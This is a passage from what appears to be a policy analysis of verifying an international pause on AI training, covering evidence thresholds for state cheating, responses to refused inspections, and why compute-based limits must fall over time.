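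Whether an act belongs on the list depends on how often a compliant state would appear to commit it. Suppose that monitors see the act in half of the quarters in which a state cheats. That evidence alone would raise a 2% prior above the 79% threshold only if monitors saw the act in fewer than 0.27% of the quarters in which the state complies, or about once in 90 years. An odd electricity reading falls far short of this standard. Expelling all inspectors, sending troops to guard a data centre or openly renouncing the pause might meet it, and so might a large secret training centre that joint inspectors have seen.

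Refusing a single inspection probably would not show that a state had defected. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, and Soviet officials were reluctant to show visitors obsolete lasers. The sequence therefore responds to a refusal with limits on the state that refused. That state could not use the declared chips at the site for training until it cleared itself by opening the site.

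With both kinds of rule in place, a cheater that wanted to avoid an immediate restart would have to leave the monitors running and keep its programme hidden, which would probably make the programme smaller and slower. But if the line depended on computing power, the parties would need to lower it as methods improved, because a training run that is safely below the line in the first year of a pause could be dangerous by the fifth. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which lets more actors violate an agreement and makes it harder to enforce. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a policy stops working.
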